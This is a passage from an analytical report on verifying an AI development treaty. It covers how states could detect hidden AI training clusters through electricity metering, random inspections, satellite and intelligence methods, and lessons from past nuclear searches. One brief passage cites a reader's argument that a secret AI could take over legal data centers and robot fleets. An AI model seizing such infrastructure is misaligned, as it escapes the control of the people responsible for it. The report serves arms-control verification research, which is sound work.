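Utilities could also monitor the lines that supply whole neighbourhoods, but a small cluster is hard to distinguish from the other loads there. An AI-written appendix to Parshall's paper describes tests that added a cluster's simulated 26 kW load to real recordings from a university campus. A detector monitoring the total load detected at least 98% of the times the cluster switched on at one building's main supply, but did no better than chance on a supply about 20 times as large. False alarms are also a problem, since one a day on each of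 the roughly 200,000 local supply lines in the United States would add up to six million a month.

### How many random inspections would it take?

Meter data are much less useful if the cluster shares a meter with a larger customer. Parshall assumes that utilities would not notice a cluster that used less than a fifth of the customer's electricity. About 235,000 American sites use enough power to mask 16 chips in this way, so inspectors would have to visit some of them at random.

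Suppose 130 of the 235,000 sites have a hidden cluster. If inspectors visit about 5,400 sites, or 2.3% of the total, each cluster has a 97.7% chance of escaping detection. The chance that all 130 escape is 0.977^130, or about 5%, so the inspectors have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Spread over a two-year training run, these visits come to fewer than 3,000 a year, while the US workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

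The next table gives Parshall's results for a run of 10^26 operations at different site sizes. The numbers of possible hosts in the last two rows follow from Parshall's formula.

| Chips per site | Power per site | Sites needed | Possible hosts | Inspections per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 26 kW | 131 | 235,000 | 2,649 |
| 128 | 205 kW | 18 | About 21,000 | 1,627 |
| 2,048 | 3.3 MW | 1 | About 700 | 329 |

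Larger clusters are easier to find because far fewer other customers use that much electricity. Smaller training runs are harder to catch. A run of 10^25 operations would need only 13 sites with 16 chips each, and inspectors would have to make about 24,000 visits a year to have the same chance of finding one.

These numbers assume that inspectors know the size of the sites and that every visit to the right place succeeds. If half of those visits failed, inspectors would need about 5,300 inspections instead of the 2,649 in the table. If they did not know the size, they would need about 6,700 even if none of those visits failed. If distributed training turned out to be as inefficient as in Rahman's simulation, there would be 4,706 hidden sites among the same 235,000 hosts, and about 150 visits in total would be enough.

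Inspectors who found one site would have to keep searching, because the others could continue without it. Under MIRI's draft treaty, a site with 16 H100e would not have to register, so its existence would not be a violation. Inspectors would have to show that it was part of a banned training run, and Rahman warns that they might not be able to.

### British Columbia's search for stolen electricity

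Utilities have found hidden loads of this size. By the early 2010s, illegal cannabis growers in British Columbia, Canada, were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year from the public utility, BC Hydro. Parshall estimates from police records that there were about 4,000 sites at the peak, each using 20 to 40 kW, though there may have been as few as 1,200 according to the appendix.

BC Hydro used about 9,000 measuring devices to compare the electricity flowing into parts of its network with the amounts on customers' meters. A gap suggested that someone was stealing power, and the utility sent crews to investigate. It says theft fell by more than 80%.

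Comparing flows can explain only part of the reduction. BC Hydro attributes it to the whole smart-meter programme, and theft had been falling since 2012, two years before the utility began using data from the network devices to find it. The method also finds only electricity that nobody pays for. An AI cluster with its own account would appear on its own meter, and one that paid through a larger customer would leave no gap between the electricity supplied and the electricity metered.

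The thefts also grew for years, from 500 gigawatt-hours in 2006 to 850 in 2011, even though they were costing BC Hydro around $100 million a year by then. Together the growers took an average of 97 MW in 2011, enough to run about 60,000 H100s at Parshall's figure of 26 kW for every 16 H100s.

Utilities have also flagged suspicious electricity use by customers who were paying their bills. In Washington State, Chelan County's utility looked for sustained jumps in electricity use and had identified 28 unauthorised cryptocurrency mines by early 2018. Sacramento's utility gave police lists of customers who might be growing cannabis. Court filings suggest that by 2023 it was flagging homes that averaged more than 3.8 kW, about a seventh of what 16 AI chips would use.

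In all these cases the utility wanted to find the load. A government hiding a cluster from its rivals could order its utilities to withhold or falsify their data. Parshall claims only that the method can work within a country whose meter readings inspectors trust, and leaves out sites that generate their own power. Grid monitoring therefore depends on the host government's cooperation and is not a national technical means. It could help a government stop companies on its territory from breaking an agreement, and a treaty could give foreign inspectors access to the meters. Without that access, a rival would have to rely on satellite images and intelligence work to find a cluster, however much electricity it used.

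## Do open-source results understate or overstate what states could detect?

Open-source results understate a government's resources for finding a rival's hidden AI cluster, because it would have spies, intercepted messages and its own satellites, which research groups lack. They also understate how hard the search would be, because the cluster's owner would be trying to hide it, unlike most of the owners whose data centers outsiders have found.

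Past searches for secret nuclear sites help show where states have an advantage over outsiders, because both looked for the same sites. States were much better placed to learn what a suspicious site was for, though they sometimes got it badly wrong. It is less clear that they were better at finding sites in the first place.

### What states have that outsiders lack

Sharper images are probably states' least important advantage. Korda (2026) reports in *Eyes in the Sky* that several companies now sell images with pixels of 25 cm or less, and that others can photograph the whole globe at 50 cm every day. Military satellites can take sharper pictures. Analysts estimated that an American image of an Iranian launch site, which President Trump posted online in 2019, had a resolution of about 10 cm. But 30 cm is enough to count the fans on a chiller, and no satellite photograph shows the chips under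 a roof.

Money is the main limit on how often open-source researchers can check an area. A government with more money could photograph every industrial district in a country repeatedly, run software over the pictures and have analysts check whatever it flagged. That would make it practical to search without a lead, although false alarms would still be a problem.

Radar satellites work at night and through clouds. Analysts can compare two radar passes over the same ground to detect changes too small to see in a photograph. Korda's example is a road that construction or heavy vehicles may have disturbed between the two passes. Companies sell radar images too, so states' main advantage is again that they can collect more.

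Outsiders have no real equivalent of secret informants and intercepted communications. Many people work on a data center, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which includes an example treaty, suggests learning about hidden ones through informants, interviews and whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues are more cautious and call the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes unclear, because it depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are.

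*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, argues that human sources will become more important as AI makes technical intelligence cheap but also fills the world with disinformation and noise.

Some state methods work only after suspicion arises. OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* reports that American authorities have secretly put location trackers in AI chip shipments, but only in selected shipments already under investigation. The table separates methods that work before suspicion arises from those that work only afterward.

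| Method | Searching a whole country | Checking a suspected site |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent satellite images | Useful during construction | Useful |
| Very sharp images | Little extra help | Useful for identifying equipment |
| Radar | Shows new earthworks | Shows traffic and small changes |
| Thermal images | Limited, because many buildings give off heat | Can show whether equipment is running |
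| Informants | Can provide the first lead | Can reveal what the computers are doing |
| Intercepted communications | Useful if the agency is already listening to the right people | Useful |
| Financial and purchasing records | Can reveal missing chips or unusual buyers | Can suggest which chips are inside |
| Trackers in shipments | No use without a suspect shipment | Can lead to the building |

The public doesn't know how well intelligence agencies already do this for AI. The US government apparently noticed the two largest alleged smuggling schemes before journalists did. However, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommended in August 2026 that intelligence agencies "develop and operationalize unilateral means of AI compute monitoring", which suggests its researchers think the agencies' current methods are inadequate.

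### Why a hidden cluster would be harder to find

A government breaking an agreement would withhold the announcements and records that led outsiders to most of their finds. It could also read the published guides to identifying data centers and change its designs accordingly, so a method could work less often once a violator knew about it.

States would have the same problem with any method their rival knew about. They keep some methods secret for this reason, so outsiders cannot tell how well those methods work.

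### Four nuclear cases

The next table compares what governments and outsiders found in four well-known cases.

| Case | First public claim | What governments had | Was it right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz, Iran | Exile group, August 2002 | US agencies reportedly knew of the site already | Yes about the site, but imprecise about its purpose |
| Al-Kibar, Syria | Press reports and outside analysts, autumn 2007, after Israel bombed it | Satellite images, then photographs from inside | Yes |
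| Missile silo fields, China | Outside researchers, summer 2021 | US Strategic Command quickly confirmed the finds | Yes |
| Alleged weapons, Iraq | US and British governments, 2002 | Informants, intercepts, images and purchasing records | No |

On 14 August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, told reporters in Washington about a secret nuclear site near Natanz, which it described as a fuel production plant. That December the Institute for Science and International Security, a small American research group, published commercial satellite images of the site and concluded that Iran was probably building a plant to enrich uranium with centrifuges. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) saw the centrifuges when they visited in February 2003.

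The outsiders needed a tip to know where to look, but they then worked out the plant's purpose better than the people who gave them the tip. Some journalists have reported that a foreign intelligence service supplied the exiles' information, though nobody has established this publicly. If so, a government was partly responsible for the discovery. Iran also did not yet have to declare the plant, because its IAEA agreement at the time required design information only 180 days before nuclear material arrived.

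Syria began building a reactor at Al-Kibar, in its eastern desert, in about 2001. American satellites photographed the building, but US officials said in 2008 that they had not been able to identify it from the images alone. The decisive evidence was photographs taken inside it, which Israel had obtained by the spring of 2007. Israel bombed the site on 6 September 2007. The Institute for Science and International Security found the building in commercial images that October, after its analysts had learned from press reports about the strike roughly where to look and what to look for. In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was very likely a reactor.

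This is the clearest case of the open-source record understating what states can do, because outsiders didn't identify the reactor until it was gone. But governments took about six years to identify it, and by then it was almost ready to operate. Colossus 1, by contrast, had chips running 109 days after the first visible work.

Korda's colleague Hans Kristensen used a short Chinese state television video of a military exercise to locate a 1,000-square-kilometre training area where China was building new types of missile silo under inflatable domes. The domes kept out the weather and blocked the view from satellites, but they gave researchers a distinctive shape to search for. Within about a month, Korda and others had found three more fields, with room for 320 silos.

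US Strategic Command wrote at the time that the public had discovered what it had been saying all along. This implies that it already knew something about the build-up, but does not show which fields it knew about or when it had found them.

The researchers searched a large territory belonging to a secretive state, and their work is the best evidence that outsiders can find things without being told where they are. However, they were looking for hundreds of nearly identical structures spread across open desert, while a hidden AI cluster might be a single building among warehouses.

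In October 2002, a US National Intelligence Estimate judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After its inspectors returned to Iraq, the IAEA told the UN Security Council on 7 March 2003 that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later, and their search teams found no stockpiles. In 2005, a presidential commission concluded that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all of their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction.

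The commission's explanation is relevant to data centers because having more images and informants did not protect the agencies from error. The claim that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories rested largely on one informant, codenamed Curveball, who had invented his story. Analysts also believed that activity at suspected chemical weapons sites had increased, but part of the apparent increase came from satellites photographing those sites more often.

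Intelligence agencies had made the opposite mistake before the 1991 Gulf War, when they missed much of Iraq's effort to enrich uranium, including a method that uses a great deal of electricity. Inspectors uncovered it after the war with help from a defector. Other secret sites may never have been discovered, so known cases cannot provide a detection rate.

### How data centers differ from nuclear sites

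Nuclear work leaves physical traces. Inspectors who visited al-Kibar in 2008, after Syria had cleared away the ruins, still found particles of processed uranium. AI training leaves nothing comparable in the soil or air. If a state removed the chips before inspectors arrived, they might find a building with a lot of power and cooling but no proof of what it had been used for.

Ordinary data centers also give an undeclared cluster much more cover than a secret uranium enrichment plant has. The world has few enrichment plants, so a new one is suspicious in itself, whereas a new data center is not. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes how the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe contrast missile silos, which are large, fixed and distinctive, with biotechnology, where the same fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Daley places large AI clusters between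 the two, because they are conspicuous industrial sites that can serve permitted and forbidden purposes at once.

A large AI cluster is easier to detect than a centrifuge plant in two respects. It needs far more electricity and has to get rid of the resulting heat, and its chips come from a narrow supply chain.

Late discovery is worse with AI because a finished model can be copied. Bombing a reactor stops it from producing plutonium, but destroying a data center does not delete copies of a model stored elsewhere. Daley says a system that detects a forbidden training run only after the model has been trained and copied "provides information, not a warning".

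### Do several weak methods add up to a strong one?

States can combine several detection methods when no single one is reliable. Suppose satellite images, informants and purchasing records each have a 40% chance of revealing a cluster. If the three are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, so the chance that at least one reveals it is about 78%.

Detection methods may not be independent. Perhaps nobody will aim a satellite, question an informant or search purchasing records without an initial tip. If there is a 50% chance of a tip, and each method then works 80% of the time, each has a 40% chance overall. Adding more methods cannot raise the combined chance above 50%, because they would all miss a cluster that never produces a tip.

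| How the three methods are related | Chance that at least one finds the cluster |
|---|---|
| All independent | 78% |
| Two depend on the same tip, one is independent | 69% |
| All depend on the same tip | 50% |
| All succeed or fail together | 40% |

The best addition to a search is therefore a method, even a weak one, that does not need the same tip as the other methods. Routine checks of chip sales are a good candidate because they can reveal missing chips before anyone suspects a particular building.

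Shared sources also cause false alarms, as happened with Iraq. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival has a hidden cluster. It then receives three reports, each four times as likely to appear if the cluster exists as if it doesn't. If the reports are independent, the probability rises to 88%. If all three repeat the same informant's story, it should rise only to 31%. An agency that didn't notice the common source would wrongly estimate 88% based on one person's account.

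Baker and colleagues describe their six layers of verification as "largely independent". That is most plausible for the three technical layers, which use features built into chips or devices attached to them. But inspectors can only use these on chips they have access to. Detecting a cluster they don't know about would therefore depend on the other three layers: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. All three rely to some extent on people who know about the project, so a small and loyal staff could weaken them all at once.

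### Published odds of detecting a covert project

The most detailed published estimates accompany the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026. The group is an American non-profit that forecasts AI progress. Its recommended "Plan A" has the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development and inspect each other's computing. The scenario is a recommendation rather than a prediction. The authors put the chance that something like it happens at 3–15%, according to Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*

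Hamamoto explains that, in the scenario, large owners and suppliers declare what they have bought and sold, and analysts in many countries compare the lists. Within a year, inspectors have accounted for every company with more than about 2,800 H100e, which is 0.001% of an implied world total of about 280 million. About 1% of sales cannot be traced to a final location, mainly because smugglers kept no customer records and owners have retired some chips. Satellite images later help locate half of the missing 1%, or roughly 1.4 million H100e.

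That last step would be difficult with satellite images. 1.4 million H100e would need about 1.2 GW of IT power at Colossus 2's ratio of computing to power, but only about 280 MW at the ratio Epoch AI projects for Google's last Omaha building in 2028. That 280 MW could be spread over 28 sites of 10 MW each. Finding half of the untraced chips is plausible if they are in large commercial data centers with careless records, but much less so if a government has deliberately dispersed them.

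The project also modelled deliberate cheating. A passage quoted in a discussion under *Additional Research for Plan A* estimates that a competent Chinese effort, starting a year before the deal, could obtain 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity (80% interval) without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence of violation". The estimate assumes that the United States carries out its side competently. The median is 1.5 million H100 equivalents, about the current size of Colossus 2. According to a reply in the discussion, this figure does not yet account for detection. The project team acknowledges that its members had different intuitions about covert projects.

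In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, says that inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% is slightly above the top of the project's interval, so it is closer to a bad case than to the median. Alexander reports that the project calculated that a state using the hidden chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

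That delay would give searchers more chances. If they had a 20% chance of finding the project each year, independent of earlier failures, they would have a 67% chance over five years and 89% over ten. But the yearly chances may not be independent, because a site that escapes notice during construction may be just as hard to see every year afterwards.

Another reply under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, apparently by one of the scenario's authors, gives an overall chance of around 10% that a covert project would reach "TED-AI" undetected before 2040. TED-AI is Plan A's term for AI that outperforms top human experts. The estimate assumes that the covert project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power the leading companies had before the deal, and that monitoring would keep it from secretly using the best legal AI systems for its research.

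The 90% also includes covert projects that stay hidden but never build such an AI, so it is not the chance of detection. In the same reply, the author puts the chance that the deal collapses or degrades significantly by then at about 50%, and so apparently considers political failure a bigger risk than successful cheating.

One reader of *AI 2040* prefers a plan in which governments destroy the factories that make advanced chips, and thinks it over 70% likely that espionage would uncover a covert project. The reader doesn't derive this figure from a model or a historical record. MIRI makes a similar judgement about illicit distributed training but gives no probability.

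The disagreement is partly about what a missed cluster could do. A reply in the *AI 2040* discussion argues that a secret project with 100,000 GPUs would gain little strategic advantage under Plan A, because legal AI would keep advancing. If the world had dismantled its chip industry, the same project might pull far ahead. The reader responds that a secret AI would be more dangerous under Plan A, since it could take over the huge legal data centers and robot fleets. Without them, a cheater would have to build factories and robots from scratch, which others would notice.

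All these figures are expert judgements or results of models built on such judgements. Nobody has tested them against a covert AI project, and the nuclear cases are too few and too different to calibrate them.

### Could China and smaller states do the same?

An agreement between the United States and China would require each country to be able to check the other's compliance, and China's capabilities are less well known than those of the United States. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces* reports that Chinese companies claimed to have tracked American aircraft carriers and aircraft before the 2026 war in Iran. One of them, MizarVision, combines Western and Chinese data. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, believes such companies buy many of their images from China's Jilin satellites.

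Repeatedly photographing a data center is easier than following a ship, so China can probably monitor known American sites well. The reports provide less evidence about whether it could find hidden ones. Some analysts think the companies exaggerate, and point out that the American operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, surprised Beijing.

China would also have an easier target in one respect, because Chinese analysts can also use most of the permits, court filings and local news reports that outsiders use to study American data centers. But a classified American government cluster would leave far fewer such records, and China might reasonably suspect that one existed.

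Few smaller states have large spy networks or satellite fleets. They can buy satellite images, but sellers can refuse. Vantor told the Inquirer that it does not sell images to Chinese entities and limits requests for areas where American, NATO and allied forces are operating. A small state would therefore have to rely on an ally's word or on a shared institution. Daley suggests a jointly governed technical secretariat that would compare records of chip use with chip inventories and request access when something looked wrong.

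### Showing the evidence to others

A government that has found a violation still has to convince others without revealing how it knows. Baker and colleagues list this as a weakness of national intelligence, which they say is harder for third parties to verify. The United States waited more than seven months after the strike on al-Kibar to release photographs from inside the reactor.

A state can present evidence and still misinterpret it. In February 2003 US Secretary of State Colin Powell presented satellite images and intercepted conversations about Iraq to the UN Security Council. Other governments could see the images and hear the recordings but could not question the informants behind some of the central claims.

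Open-source evidence can help because anyone can check it. A government that learned from a spy about a hidden data center could publish only the location, and other countries could buy their own images of it. Korda says diplomats already use independent estimates of nuclear arsenals to talk to their counterparts without disclosing secrets. Those estimates can be very accurate. In 2010 Kristensen and a colleague put the American stockpile at 5,100 warheads, shortly before the government declassified the true number, 5,113.

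Public images could show that an undeclared building with heavy cooling exists, but not what its computers are doing. The accused state could say the building was an ordinary data center, much as some Chinese commentators said the first silo field was a wind farm. Public images would therefore be most useful for justifying a demand to inspect the site.

Korda also warns about manipulated satellite images and AI-generated fakes. Images from several companies, including older images from their archives, would be harder to dismiss. Readers should still ask where an outside group got its lead, because if a government supplied it, the images independently confirm the building but not the government's account of what is inside.

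### How much doubt is acceptable?

Whether an agreement is verifiable depends partly on how much risk governments will accept, so better detection alone would not settle the question. Daley illustrates this with the negotiations to ban all nuclear tests. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to examine some of the doubtful cases. But the Soviets worried that inspectors would spy.

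To illustrate the difference between three inspections and seven, suppose that 100 suspicious tremors occur in a year, ten of them are secret tests, and inspectors choose at random which ones to visit. Three inspections would have a 27% chance of catching at least one test, and seven would have a 53% chance. Science can help calculate these probabilities, but it cannot determine whether 27% is enough to deter cheating or 53% is enough to justify the risk of espionage.

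Daley writes that neither government got its number from a technical expert. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and the dispute was one of the obstacles. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed intrusive inspections.

Opponents of a complete ban also pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The effect was real, but how much it mattered depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and the other signs a cheater would leave. Opponents emphasised the assumptions most favourable to the cheater, while supporters pointed to the difficulty of the method and the consequences of getting caught.

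Daley expects similar arguments about AI. Negotiators would have to decide how large an undeclared training run the system must detect, with what probability and how quickly. More intrusive monitoring would reduce doubt but could reveal military work and commercial secrets. He also warns that opponents could present every imaginable form of cheating as proof that an agreement was worthless.

Daley recommends that states test detection methods together, before their positions harden, and publish the error ranges. The precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which developed and tested ideas that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. That work took two decades, and Daley thinks an AI counterpart would need to work much faster.
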